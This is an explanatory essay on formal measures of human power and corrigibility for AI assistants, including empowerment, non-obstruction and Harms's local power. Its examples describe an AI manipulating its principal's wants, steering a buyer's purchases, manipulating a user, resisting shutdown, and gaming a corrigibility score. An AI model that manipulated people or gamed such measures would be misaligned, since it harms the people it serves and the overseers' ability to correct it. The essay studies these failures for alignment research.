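# Scoring an AI's effect on human power against counterfactually sampled values

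## Why an AI might be scored on power instead of preferences

Designers who train an AI system to help people have to choose a quantity for training to increase. They usually choose preference satisfaction: the system is told what a person wants, or infers it from behaviour, and is scored on how well it brings that about. A smaller line of research scores the system on the person's power instead, meaning how well he or she could pursue many different ends. This research includes Alex Turner's principle of non-obstruction and Max Harms's formula for power across randomly drawn values. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) count the goals a person can reach.

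Much of the interest in scoring an AI on human power comes from the claim that it reduces the incentive to manipulate people. An AI scored on satisfying people's wants can raise its score by changing those wants. If the score instead covers a range of possible wants that the designers fixed in advance, changing what a person actually wants should not by itself raise the score.

### Serving a want and replacing it

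Suppose Ana wants to play a piano piece at her sister's wedding in a year. At the end of the year, her AI assistant receives 10 points if she has what she wants at that point and 0 otherwise, minus points for effort. Teaching her takes 3 points of effort and gives her a 60% chance of playing the piece, so the expected score is 0.6 × 10 − 3 = 3. The assistant could instead spend the year persuading her that a good recording would suit the wedding better. This takes 1 point of effort and has a 90% chance of working, and once she wants the recording she is certain to have it. If it doesn't work, she still wants to play but fails because she has had no lessons. The expected score is 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8.

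Replacement wins partly because it takes less effort, but it would still win by 9 to 6 if effort carried no penalty, because the new want is also more likely to be satisfied. The figures are invented, but the ordering depends only on whether Ana can be persuaded to want something that is easier or more certain to be satisfied. The score doesn't reflect any problem, since Ana is probably content at the end of the year.

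One fix is to score the assistant on what Ana wanted at the start. Talking her round then yields −1, and teaching still yields 3. But the assistant now has to know what she wanted, and it is still scored on her January wish even if she drops it in June for good reasons of her own. Heitzig and Potham do not try to learn people's current goals, on the grounds that preferences change, behaviour does not settle what they are, and predictions of them remain uncertain.

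### What a power score measures

Ana is the *principal*, the person whose power the AI's score depends on. A *policy* is a rule that determines what an agent does in each situation it may meet. Ana and the assistant each have one. A *value function* gives every outcome a number for how good it is, and a goal is the simple case in which an outcome either counts or does not. (Papers on reinforcement learning, which trains agents by reward, usually call this a reward function and use "value function" for the total reward an agent can expect from a given state onward.) Ana's *actual values* are the ones she holds, which the assistant may be able to influence. *Sampled values* are value functions that the designers draw from a fixed *sampling distribution*, Q, only to compute the score.

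For each sampled value function V, one asks what Ana could expect to achieve, as V measures it, if she pursued V as well as she is able while the AI follows its policy. This is her *attainable utility* for V. In its simplest form the *power score* is the average:

power score = average, over V drawn from Q, of Ana's attainable utility for V

Suppose Q gives equal weight to playing the piece, running a marathon and holding a conversation in Portuguese, each worth 10 points. With piano lessons on offer, her chances of achieving these goals if she tries are 60%, 20% and 20%, so her attainable utilities are 6, 2 and 2. If the assistant spends the year praising recordings, her utilities are 0, 2 and 2, the same as under the *null policy*, the baseline in which the AI does nothing. The table compares the three scoring rules, and its power column leaves out effort.

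| Assistant's policy | Satisfaction of what Ana wants at year's end | Satisfaction of what she wanted at the start | Power score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teach piano | 3 | 3 | 3.3 |
| Talk her round to a recording | 8 | −1 | 1.3 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 1.3 |

The year of persuasion now scores no higher than doing nothing. The last column doesn't depend on what Ana actually wants, so the AI gains nothing by changing it. For the same reason, the piano counts for no more than the marathon, even though she doesn't want to run one.

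Power scores also appeal to researchers whose main concern is human control over AI. *Corrigibility* is an AI's readiness to be corrected or shut down, without manipulating the people who would do it. Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, propose making it an AI model's sole overriding aim, which they describe as empowering a principal to guide, correct and control the model. The condition about manipulation is important because an AI could leave people physically able to switch it off but make them not want to, a distinction Turner drew when talking to Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP.

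### From empowerment to attainable utility

The oldest of these measures had nothing to do with assistance. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, wanted a utility function that would serve any animal or robot without a designer tuning it case by case. Sugar gives a bacterium more options, they observed, as status does a chimpanzee and money a person, and Othello strategy had advanced once players began to count their available moves. Their measure treats action as the sending of a message. An agent performs a sequence of n actions, and n steps later its sensors are in some state. *Empowerment* is the greatest amount of information, in bits, that the later state can carry about the actions:

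empowerment = maximum, over all ways of choosing the actions, of I(actions; later sensor state)

Here I is mutual information, the average amount one quantity reveals about another. If every action sequence has one certain result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of results the agent can tell apart, so four results give 2 bits. If the agent's actions don't affect what it senses, empowerment is zero. Because goals play no part in the measure, Klyubin and colleagues accept that an agent in a dark world that could produce a flash and see it would keep both the flash and its eyes, whether or not they were useful.

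Fifteen years later, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) rewarded an assistant for somebody else's empowerment in *AvE*. Their assistant's reward is the human's empowerment, multiplied by a weight, plus any general reward the task already has, such as one for avoiding collisions. They illustrate the idea with a robot that operates four doors. A robot that guesses at the person's goal may open the wrong door. A robot that tries to increase the person's empowerment opens two doors and leaves the others shut, because one is too small for the person and the other leads to a place the person can already reach.

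They then compared the two approaches in a grid world where heavy blocks hemmed in a simulated person and only the assistant could move them. When the person was in the centre and the guessing assistant had two candidate goals, one of them correct, it succeeded every time, in 2.6 steps on average. Its success rate fell to 55% when the true goal was missing from its list, and to 50% when every square was a candidate. It typically failed by pushing a block onto the true goal, after which the person waited beside the block and gave no further clue. The empowerment assistant succeeded every time but took 4.8 steps. An assistant that guesses well is therefore faster, and the case for empowerment depends on how often guesses are bad.

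Myers and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, made the method work in larger settings, among them the cooperative cooking game Overcooked. Their "effective" empowerment measures how much a person's actions influence the future given the way the person currently behaves, not the most they could influence it. In one kitchen layout their assistant helped a simulated cook to a score of 91, against 69 for an assistant that moved at random and 39 for one that inferred rewards. They also proved a link to values. Assume that the human's reward function comes from a uniform distribution, that the human picks better actions more often to a degree β, and that every state is reachable. Then, over a long enough horizon,

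√(effective empowerment) ≤ (β/e) × average reward

where e is the constant 2.718… and the average runs over the possible reward functions. High empowerment therefore guarantees a certain average. The theorem does not settle how the human fares on the one reward function that he or she actually has, and it covers one person only. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) demonstrates that an assistant which empowers its user can leave a bystander's actions all leading to the same future state.

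Turner began averaging over values to address a separate problem, the irreversible damage an AI might do while pursuing a badly specified task. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) penalised an agent for any change, compared with doing nothing, in its own ability to optimise a set of auxiliary reward functions. These functions were random, so they contained no information about what the designers wanted, yet as few as five were enough to discourage side effects in small grid worlds. On AXRP, Filan asked Turner why the measure did not track the human's loss of ability, which seems closer to what is bad about a side effect. Turner answered that it is hard to quantify what actions a human has available.

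*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses this idea to define an agent's power as the best value it could obtain from its current state, averaged over a distribution of reward functions and corrected for the reward it gets just for starting there. The paper uses the definition to show when capable agents would tend to gather power for themselves. Scoring an AI on the principal's power instead applies the same kind of average to the principal.

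### Counting states and averaging over values

Extra options tend to raise both empowerment and average attainable utility, so the two measures often agree. Suppose each sampled value function assigns every end state an independent random number, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A person who can reach only one end state has an average attainable utility of 1/2. If the person can choose the best of two end states, the average rises to 2/3, and with three it rises to 3/4. Empowerment in the same three cases is 0, 1 and 1.58 bits.

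Counting reachable outcomes and averaging over sampled values can give different results when some options differ in ways that no sampled value function registers. If a shop adds a second shade of white paint, and every value function in Q rates the two shades alike, the count rises but the average doesn't change. A new road to a hospital may add only one outcome to the count and still raise the average a great deal, if many of the sampled value functions give weight to health. In a world without chance, counting ranks situations the same way as averaging over one particular choice of values, in which each goal is to reach exactly one state and all states are weighted equally. Turner and colleagues recover an earlier reachability measure as a special case of their own in much the same way. Heitzig and Potham take an approach in between, using sets of states as goals.

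Empowerment also misses some differences in what an agent can achieve over time, because it measures only how much the agent's actions reveal about the state at one later moment. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) constructs two situations with equal empowerment at every horizon, although the agent can secure an intermediate reward and a later one independently of each other in only one of them. An average over values detects the difference. However, somebody must choose the distribution over values, Q, and that choice can decide the result. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* notes that if Q contains only a reward for being in an inescapable terminal state, that state has maximal power.

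### Three kinds of influence

Ana's assistant needed to be persuasive, and current AI systems are. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Elite competitive debaters, who had helped choose the issues and done about eight hours of paid research, moved opinion by 8.3 points relative to a neutral chat. The AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and the AI raised it by about 21 pence.

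The AI's effect on attitudes faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 among participants whom the researchers surveyed again five to ten months later. But those participants had only one short conversation with the AI, and an assistant may talk to its principal every day. The researchers had also instructed the systems to persuade, so the results show that they can, but not whether an assistant trained on satisfaction would learn to do it the way Ana's did.

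"Persuasion" covers several things that affect a power score differently. *Value change* alters what the principal wants. For example, a man who never cared about watches comes to want one after months of seeing them praised in his feed. *Action steering* makes the principal act the same way whatever they want. A doorstep seller refuses to leave until the householder signs a contract, so even householders who don't want it sign. *Belief steering* changes what the principal thinks is true, and so what they do. A landlord falsely tells a tenant that there is nothing else to rent nearby, so she renews a lease she would otherwise have given up. She still wants a cheaper flat in the same district, and she would still have left if she had wanted to move to another city.

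One can picture a person's policy as a table that lists an action for every set of values. Value change moves the person to a different row, action steering puts the same action in every row, and belief steering changes the actions in the rows to fit a different picture of the world. Fixing the sampled values in advance directly addresses value change. Its effect on action and belief steering depends on how a given formula models the principal's choices and beliefs.

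A single conversation can do all of this at once, and a shift in someone's support for a policy does not show whether their values or beliefs changed. Some evidence suggests that much of the shift in these experiments came from changed beliefs. Across the groups of persuaders that Hackenburg and colleagues compared, the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%. When the researchers limited an AI to human message lengths and typing speeds, it made about a third as many claims and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Participants were poor judges of accuracy, as the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

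## Manipulation as choices that no longer depend on what a person wants

Alex Turner's *non-obstruction* also starts from a person's policy, pictured as a table with an action for every set of values. Turner proposed it in 2020 to explain why people want AI systems to be corrigible. He argued that correcting an AI is mostly a means of ensuring that it does not get in the way of whatever the person turns out to want.

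### No goal may lose

The definition needs a set S of goals and a function, *pol*, that maps each goal to the plan the person would follow for it. (Turner uses "goal" for any value function over end states, not only for the all-or-nothing kind.) If P is having blue walls, pol(P) is the person's best plan for getting blue walls. A clumsy or badly informed person has worse plans, so pol reflects competence as well as aims. Turner calculates the attainable utility for P by assuming that the person follows pol(P). An AI is non-obstructive with respect to S if, for every P in S,

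attainable utility for P with the AI on ≥ attainable utility for P with the AI off

Turner would tolerate a very small loss, to exclude trivial counterexamples. He also limits the comparison to a period such as a year, before some other powerful AI changes the world. He ignores goals that any AI would frustrate, such as the goal that nobody ever switches on an AI.

Turner illustrates the definition with a small game. A person decides whether to switch on an AI. If it stays off, the person chooses between donuts and dogs. If it is switched on, the AI chooses among pancakes, donuts and dogs, and the game ends. Only the AI can produce pancakes. The table shows how the game plays out for three invented value functions. Its last column adds an AI that is not in Turner's game. This AI makes pancakes available and then lets the person choose.

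| Value of pancakes, donuts, dogs | AI off | AI picks pancakes | AI picks donuts | AI picks dogs | AI adds pancakes, person chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 10, 0 | 10 | 6 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 0, 4, 10 | 10 | 0 | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| 10, 4, 0 | 4 | 10 | 4 | 0 | 10 |

An AI that picks donuts doesn't harm the donut lover or the pancake lover, but it leaves the dog lover 6 points worse off than with the AI off. Picking pancakes or dogs also leaves somebody worse off, because the AI has a single policy, which can't vary with a goal it doesn't know. The AI can still do well across many goals by leaving the decision to the person, whose plan can vary with the goal. Turner notes that the AI could also act on a goal the person announces each turn, in which case the information still comes from the person.

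He draws such comparisons as an *attainable utility landscape*, a graph with goals along the horizontal axis and the person's attainable utility for each goal as the height. One line is for the AI being off and another is for it being on. He draws the "off" line as fairly flat, because people can do moderately well at most things if they try. An AI that makes as many paperclips as possible produces an "on" line with a tall spike at paperclips and almost nothing elsewhere. A dictator AI that enforces the values people held when they built it also obstructs most goals. An AI that helps with nearly everything but blocks torture is non-obstructive with respect to any S that leaves torture out, so the choice of S determines which losses count.

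A non-obstructive AI doesn't leave the person worse off under any goal in S, so it never lowers a power score that averages only over goals in S, however the sampling distribution Q weights them. But a power score can rise even when the person does worse under some goals.

### The blue shoes

Turner considers a policy manipulative if it reliably steers a person into one kind of action whatever the person's preferences might have been. In his example, he asks an AI to help him choose shoes. If he would end up buying blue ones no matter which shoes he liked to begin with, he argues, the AI is probably manipulating him.

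This is action steering, where the action is the same in every row of the table. Suppose there are five shoe colours and five goals, each worth 1 if the buyer gets the matching pair and 0 otherwise. Without the AI, he would buy the colour he likes, so all five attainable utilities are 1. With the AI on, he buys blue whatever his goal, so the utilities are 1 for blue and 0 for the other four. Attainable utility has fallen for four goals, so the AI is obstructive, and the average has dropped to 0.2. A buyer who wanted blue all along still gets blue, so nobody could detect the steering by watching him alone. They would also need to know what he would have bought if he had preferred another colour.

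Turner's "probably" is necessary because buyers with different tastes can make the same purchase for innocent reasons. If the shop stocks only blue shoes in the buyer's size, the buyer will end up with blue shoes whatever their taste, even with the AI off, so the AI has obstructed nothing. Honest advice usually leaves the purchase dependent on taste. If an AI truthfully reports that the red pair leaks, a buyer who cares most about dry feet will avoid it, while one who cares only about colour may still buy it. Turner (2021) similarly separates persuasion from manipulation in *Formalizing Policy-Modification Corrigibility*, describing non-manipulative persuasion as introducing true facts, without filtering them, in a way that does not automatically override the person.

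The shoe test misses some cases that the inequality detects. The tenant whose landlord lied about other flats still made a choice that depended on what she wanted, so the shoe test misses the lie. But the lie lowered her chance of finding a cheaper flat nearby, and the inequality detects that loss as long as pol describes what she would actually do after hearing the lie.

### When the taste itself has changed

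Suppose the buyer likes red shoes in January. An AI praises blue shoes to him for months, and in June he wants a blue pair and buys one. Whether this counts as obstruction depends on how we interpret pol(P).

If the goal stays fixed throughout, pol(red) is the plan of someone who keeps wanting red shoes, and it ends in red shoes whether the AI is on or off. The same is true of every other colour. The AI that changed the man's taste therefore passes the test, because no goal is achieved less well with the AI on.

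Alternatively, P can be the man's taste when the AI is switched on, and pol(P) can cover everything a man with that taste goes on to do, including changing his mind. The man who starts out liking red then ends up with blue shoes, his attainable utility for red falls from 1 to 0, and the AI counts as obstructive. Turner's wording fits this reading better, since he asks about the preferences the buyer had to begin with. However, this reading also counts an AI as obstructive if its honest conversation about colours led the man to a taste he is glad to have, because he is still scored on his January taste, as Ana is on her January wish.

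On this second reading, the shoe test and the inequality can disagree. An AI could make everyone who likes red prefer blue, and everyone who likes blue prefer red. What people buy would still depend entirely on their original taste, so the AI would pass the shoe test, even though both groups would buy shoes they would not have wanted in January.

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) makes the definition more explicit by listing changes in values and changes in behaviour separately. It studies an AI that a human can ask to shut down. Each case pairs a new utility function for the human with a new rule for when the human asks for shutdown. The AI is non-obstructive for a list of such pairs if, in every case, the human does at least as well by the new utility function as if the AI had shut down. This baseline differs from Turner's, which is an AI that nobody switched on.

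The running example is a chatbot trained to maximise the time people spend talking to it. One version manipulates its user and then does the reverse of what the user asks, so that it still shuts down whenever the user's actual values require it. This version is obstructive, but that shows only when it is tested against values the user doesn't hold. If the user's values changed so that they simply wanted the chatbot to obey, it would give them a utility of −1, compared with 0 from shutting down.

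Carey and Everitt also prove a link between non-obstruction and corrigibility. They call an AI obedient if it always shuts down properly on request. They call a human vigilant if, given what they know, they request shutdown whenever letting the AI continue looks worse than stopping it. An AI is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive for every change in values and behaviour that preserves vigilance. This partly confirms Michael Dennis's conjecture that corrigibility might be the only way to be non-obstructive.

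The theorem still allows an AI to influence what people want. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that an AI could alter the human's mood or preferences if it also did enough good, even under a stricter property of theirs, which adds the condition that shutting the AI down must not leave the human badly off. For example, it might cure cancer while manipulating the human into giving it more computing power. A vigilant human would let it continue because the combination is still better than shutdown. Non-obstruction is weaker than the stricter property, so it permits this too.

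Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, doubts that any version of attainable utility can separate good influence on goals from bad. His *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* argues that these ideas treat people as free to choose, as if nothing caused their decisions. But a person's deepest desires have causes, and an AI can be one of them. To challenge a related definition of agency, Byrnes imagines an AI that brainwashes him into deeply wanting paperclips. He then carries out a clever plan to make them. He would still meet that definition, although most people would say he had lost his agency.

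A reply under his post gives a reason to expect a precise notion of manipulation to exist. The commenter argues that a general intelligence probably divides problems into subproblems, and that it could not work if the parts handling them kept overwriting one another's goals. Byrnes answers that human minds don't consist of such literal modules. Even if the commenter is right, the argument does not provide the definition needed for the January buyer's case.

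### Measuring how far a person can change the AI

Turner's second measure doesn't mention goals. He wanted to quantify how far an AI lets a person modify it, and he imagined a game in which each player's actions can alter the other's policy. *Policy-modification corrigibility* is

maximum, over all ways of choosing the person's policy, of I(person's policy now; AI's policy later)

given the current state and the AI's current policy. The construction follows empowerment, except that the "message" travels from the person's policy to the AI's later policy and not from actions to sensors. For two uncertain quantities x and y, the mutual information is

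I = sum, over all pairs (x, y), of p(x, y) × log₂[p(x, y) / (p(x) × p(y))]

where p stands for probability. The ratio compares how often two things occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated.

Suppose the person's policy is either to enter "water the garden" or to enter "mow the lawn", each with probability 1/2. If the AI adopts whatever the person enters, the pairs water–water and mow–mow each have probability 1/2, twice the 1/4 they would have if the AI picked each task half the time regardless of the instruction. Each pair contributes 1/2 × log₂ 2 = 1/2, so the total is 1 bit, and one can tell from the AI's later policy exactly what the person entered. If the AI always waters the garden, the total is 0. If it adopts the wrong policy a quarter of the time, the total is about 0.19 bits. The "maximum" is the highest total that any weighting of the person's policies gives,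 and in these examples equal weights give it.

In Turner's toy example, a person and an AI decide the colour of a room's walls, and the person can reprogram the AI through a terminal. If the AI disables the terminal at once, or always forces one colour, it scores the minimum. It can also manipulate, meaning that with some probability it gets its colour whatever the person does and ignores any attempt to reprogram it. The higher that probability, the lower the score. Persuasion doesn't lower the score, because the person presumably has policies that ignore it. One commenter objected that this works only because the rules of the game already label certain moves as manipulation. In a real application, somebody would have to define manipulation, and the AI could use any method the definition left out.

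An AI can also behave terribly and still get a high score, as Turner points out. An AI that mows when told to water, and waters when told to mow, still scores 1 bit. A person who works out the pattern can ask for the opposite, but the score is the same even if they never do. An AI that kills the person just before adopting the policy they requested also scores well, because the request still determined the policy. The score does not reflect how difficult it is to correct the AI. An AI can raise its score by offering settings that never affect any decision, and it may be able to steer people towards changing only what it would do in situations that never arise.

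Readers added two more failures. In one hypothetical case, an AI could follow any of 10³⁰ good policies or 10⁵⁰ bad ones. Full control over which bad policy it follows is then worth about 166 bits, but full control over which good policy it follows is worth only about 100. The other failure comes from taking a maximum over all possible human policies, including ones nobody would adopt. A reader called tailcalled, commenting on the post, observed that an AI could score highly by obeying anyone who first enters its torture chamber. Turner replied that he was offering a measurement, not a solution to corrigibility, and he had already warned in the post that the measure was "definitely not safe for a smart AI to optimize against".

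### Three demands that conflict

A designer could require that no goal in S loses attainable utility, that the average over goals rises, or that a lot of information flows from the person's policy to the AI's. Suppose a person has ten goals, each with an attainable utility of 100 when the AI is off. The table compares three hypothetical AIs.

| AI | Change in attainable utility | Does any goal lose? | Change in average | Information flow |
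|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the person money, then shuts itself off for good | +1 for every goal | No | +1 | 0 bits |
| Helps a great deal with nine goals and has one switch with two settings | +10 for nine goals, −1 for the tenth | Yes | +8.9 | 1 bit |
| Accepts any of 1,024 useless programs and wastes the person's time | −1 for every goal | Yes | −1 | 10 bits |

Only the AI that gives money away is non-obstructive. The helpful AI has the best average, and the useless one has by far the highest information flow. Of the three demands, information flow is the hardest to defend on its own, because it doesn't depend on whether the changes a person can make are worth having.

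Choosing between the other two is harder. A critic of non-obstruction objected that it ranks a gain of 1 for a single goal, with no change elsewhere, above a loss of 1 for that goal and a gain of 10 for all the others. In his more realistic case, a group of people don't yet know whether they want P or Q, and for now they would follow the same plan for both. The plan is excellent for Q but achieves only 40% of what is possible for P. An AI knows of another plan that is 99% as good for Q and much better for P. If it tells them, the attainable utility for Q will probably fall slightly, so strict non-obstruction requires it to keep quiet.

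In their discussion, Turner suggested allowing a small margin, and the critic gave the example of requiring each goal to keep at least 98% of its unaided attainable utility. The AI could then mention the better plan. The helpful AI in the table would also pass, since its worst result is 99 out of 100. The critic did not see how to calculate the right margin in general.

An average has no such limit on individual losses. If the tenth goal in the table lost 80 points instead of 1, the average would still rise by 1. The AI's score would go up even though a person whose actual goal was the tenth would lose most of what they could otherwise achieve.

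### How much depends on "pol"

Calculating every figure in that table requires knowing what the person would do for each of the ten goals, with the AI on and with it off. One commenter said that non-obstruction depends heavily on pol, and the critic who raised the case of P and Q argued that there is no satisfactory way to specify it.

If pol always finds good plans, an AI can pass while putting people in great danger. It may leave them well off only if they act perfectly, so that an ordinary mistake ruins them. The attainable utilities look high because the calculation assumes that nobody makes mistakes.

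If pol includes realistic mistakes, helping someone can set back their goal. Suppose someone wants to minimise a quantity, but a hidden bug makes their software maximise it instead. Giving them money would then make things worse for that goal. The AI could warn them about the bug, but the warning may cause a delay that sets back another goal in S.

Realistic mistakes also change the "off" line. The critic expected people to become very good at optimising while often aiming at the wrong target, so the line would have spikes even without the AI. His example was a world that people accidentally optimise for an enthusiast of 1980s hairstyles. If the enthusiast's goal is in S, a non-obstructive AI has to protect that outcome, even if everybody would later regret it. Turner expected a smoother line. Each point on it represents what people could achieve if they tried their hardest for that goal,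 and he thought they would usually find reasonable ways to pursue it.

His main reply was that non-obstruction is a frame for understanding what people want from corrigibility. He never meant it as a constraint for an AI to satisfy while searching for a high-scoring policy, and he compared it to Kepler's laws, which are not a plan for getting to the moon. He agreed that computing the landscape properly would be extremely hard. He also pointed out that if a person's plans are bad enough, even a fully corrigible AI won't produce good outcomes.

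That is a reasonable defence of a definition, since we can see that the AI in the shoe shop is obstructive without knowing how its customer would pursue every goal he might have had. But training requires computing a number, so a formula meant for training, such as Harms's average over randomly drawn values, must include some estimate of how people would act on values they don't hold.

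## Harms's measure of power over randomly drawn values

Harms makes that estimate using a probability for each action a person might take under each set of values. He published the formula in June 2024 in a series of essays on corrigibility. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. In the series overview, *0. CAST* (Harms, 2024), he describes the essays as independent research that his MIRI colleagues don't necessarily endorse, and the formula as a starting point for further work. CAST stands for "corrigibility as singular target", a proposal he and Potham later presented together.

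Harms withdrew the formula in November 2025, and he wrote in a note added to the overview that it "failed catastrophically". A later section explains why. The construction is still useful because it separates getting what one wants from getting it through one's own choices, which attainable utility combines.

Harms wanted to measure manipulation, which he considers the hard part of corrigibility. He sees manipulation as roughly the opposite of empowering someone, so he began by trying to measure power.

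### The causal graph

Informally, Harms says that people have power over some part of the world if their values shape it through what they do. To make this precise he draws a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. The graph has four nodes, which he illustrates with a person called Alice:

- *Values* (V) are what Alice cares about.
- *Actions* (A) are what she deliberately does.
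- The *Domain* (D) is the one aspect of the world over which her power is in question, such as her diet or whether Bob likes her.
- The *Environment* (X) is everything further back that influences the other three, including her genes, any attempt to brainwash her, and the AI's policy.

The Environment has an arrow to every other node. Values have arrows to Actions and the Domain, and Actions have an arrow to the Domain.

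The arrow from Values directly to the Domain represents ways that Alice's values can affect the Domain other than through her deliberate actions. For example, her face may show that she would like pizza while she orders cake, and someone who notices may bring her pizza.

Harms assumes for simplicity that no environment completely rules out any set of values, and that no set of values completely rules out any action, including doing nothing. Even a thoroughly brainwashed Alice therefore has some tiny chance of holding any given set of values, so Harms can consider what she would do in the same environment under values she almost certainly doesn't hold.

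Lower-case letters stand for particular settings of the nodes: x is an environment, v a value function, a an action and d an outcome in the Domain. P is the best available account of how the world works, which could be the designers' beliefs or the AI's. P(A | x, v) is the probability of each action given environment x and the person's values v. It serves the same purpose as Turner's pol, but it gives a probability distribution over actions instead of a single plan, so it can include ordinary mistakes. P(D | x, v, a) is the probability of each outcome given x, v and a.

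v(d) is the number that value function v gives to outcome d. Harms keeps all value functions within the same range, because one that could reach a million would outweigh the rest, but he doesn't stretch each one to fill that range. If someone rates broccoli, cake and pizza at 1, 2 and 3 on a scale from −100 to 100, they presumably care about other things far more than dinner. Stretching their ratings to −100, 0 and 100 would treat dinner as the only thing they care about.

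### Local power

*Local power* is Alice's power in one environment, x, if she has one particular value function, v. Calculating it involves five random draws:

1. a second value function, v′, from the sampling distribution Q;
2. an action, a, that Alice would take if her values were v;
3. an outcome, d, that would follow if her values were v′ but she still took action a;
4. an action, a′, that she would take if her values were v′;
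5. an outcome, d′, that would follow if her values were v′ and she took action a′.

Then

local power(x, v) = average of v(d) − average of v(d′)

where the averages run over many repetitions of the draws. In symbols, v′ comes from Q, a from P(A | x, v), d from P(D | x, v′, a), a′ from P(A | x, v′) and d′ from P(D | x, v′, a′).

Both terms use v to rate the outcome, and in both, the world responds to v′ wherever it responds directly to values. The terms differ only in Alice's action, which fits v in the first term and v′ in the second. Local power is therefore how much better Alice does, by the standard of v, when she acts on v than when she acts on v′.

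The second value function corrects a flaw in an earlier version of the definition, in which Harms compared the action Alice would choose with doing nothing. Suppose an AI waits until she does anything at all, then reads her desires from her body language and rearranges the world to suit them. Acting leaves her much better off than not acting, so the earlier version would credit her with a lot of power, even though it makes no difference which action she picks. Drawing the outcome under v′ instead tests whether the world would follow her action even if it were a mistake that didn't match her values.

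Statisticians separate causal routes in much the same way. Suppose a drug prevents strokes partly by lowering blood pressure and partly by other means. Statisticians isolate the part that works through blood pressure by estimating how many strokes patients would have without the drug, and how many they would have without it if their blood pressure still fell as it would on the drug. *Bayesian Mediation Analysis for Individualized Treatment Rules* (2026) defines this "natural indirect effect" as the effect of changing the intermediate variable while holding the treatment fixed. In local power, Alice's values correspond to the drug and her actions to blood pressure, though Harms does not draw this comparison himself.

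### Queen Alice's dinner

Harms illustrates local power with a queen, also called Alice, whose servants bring her broccoli, cake or pizza. The Domain is her diet. She values broccoli at −50, cake at 10 and pizza at 80, on a scale from −100 to 100. She orders her favourite dish 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. To draw v′, Harms gives each dish a random whole number from −100 to 100, with every number equally likely.

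At first the servants are clumsy. They bring what she ordered 70% of the time and each of the other dishes 15% of the time, and they take no notice of her body language. There are three ways for pizza to arrive: she orders it and they get it right, or she orders cake or broccoli and they bring pizza by mistake. The chance of pizza is

0.9 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 0.15 + 0.05 × 0.15 = 0.645

Cake and broccoli each have a chance of 0.1775. The first term of her local power is therefore

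0.645 × 80 + 0.1775 × 10 + 0.1775 × (−50) = 44.5

For the second term, Alice orders according to a random v′. Each dish is equally likely to be the favourite, so each arrives a third of the time. The average by her real ratings is (80 + 10 − 50)/3, or about 13.3. Her local power is 44.5 − 13.3, or about 31, which Harms also expresses as roughly 15% of the distance from the worst possible rating to the best.

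Next, suppose the servants always bring what she orders. The first term rises to 0.9 × 80 + 0.05 × 10 + 0.05 × (−50) = 70, and the second remains 13.3. Her local power increases to about 57 (Harms writes "about 56"), as one would expect with better servants.

In the third case, the servants ignore her orders, read her body language and always bring her favourite. The real Alice gets pizza every night, which she rates at 80. But in the formula's first term, the servants bring whatever someone with v′ would like best. The average rating is 13.3, the same as in the second term, so her local power is 0. If the outcome in the first term depended on v instead, these servants would score 80 − 13.3, about 67, which is higher than the score of the servants who obey her.

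If the servants obey her perfectly on a randomly chosen half of the nights and read her body language on the other half, her local power is about 28, half of what perfect obedience gives her.

### Why satisfaction can count for nothing

The servants who read body language pass Turner's test of non-obstruction. They leave Alice at least as well off as the clumsy servants do under every value function, because she always gets her favourite. They would also score well on a plain average of attainable utility. But they score zero on Harms's formula, because Alice's decisions don't affect what she eats.

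Many people would still prefer such servants, because they never make Alice eat broccoli, whereas perfectly obedient ones bring it on the one night in twenty when she orders it against her own taste. In a discussion under his essay, Harms understood one reader to believe that an AI may as well do what people want instead of what they say, as long as it is right about what they want. He objected that such an AI, if confident that it knew better than its principal, would not stop when told to shut down. The reader accepted Harms's summary of his view but called it only narrowly true, because it is hard to convey to an AI exactly the right sense of "what I want".

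Harms's objection is convincing if the AI could be wrong about what the person wants, because the person can then correct it by ordering it to stop. The objection is weaker in the dinner example, where a mistake spoils one meal. The score of zero is best understood as a judgement about the person's control, not their welfare. Harms intended the formula for machines that people may urgently need to stop, where it matters that an order still works when the machine believes they want something else.

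In the formula, reading someone's mind differs from obeying them only because the modeller has decided which behaviour counts as an action. Alice's order is an action, while her facial expression is part of the direct arrow from Values to the Domain. If she learns that the servants watch her face and starts deliberately raising an eyebrow for cake, her expression becomes an action. Her local power then rises from 0 to about 67 if her expression always matches her favourite, although the servants behave exactly as before. Harms distinguishes deliberate actions from reflexes, but many real signals are partly both, such as a sigh, or a half-finished message that an AI on a phone can see before the phone's owner deletes it.

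### Obeying in reverse

The formula avoids one weakness of Turner's policy-modification corrigibility. Turner's measure counts bits of information, so an AI that does the opposite of what it is told scores as high as an obedient one.

Suppose Alice's servants follow her orders by a fixed but perverse code. An order for pizza brings broccoli, an order for cake brings pizza and an order for broccoli brings cake. Anyone who knows the code can work out from her dinner exactly what she ordered, so as much information passes as with perfect obedience. But if she keeps ordering her favourite 90% of the time, the first term of her local power is

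0.9 × (−50) + 0.05 × 80 + 0.05 × 10 = −40.5

and subtracting 13.3 gives about −54. Her local power is negative because acting on her own values serves her worse than acting on random ones.

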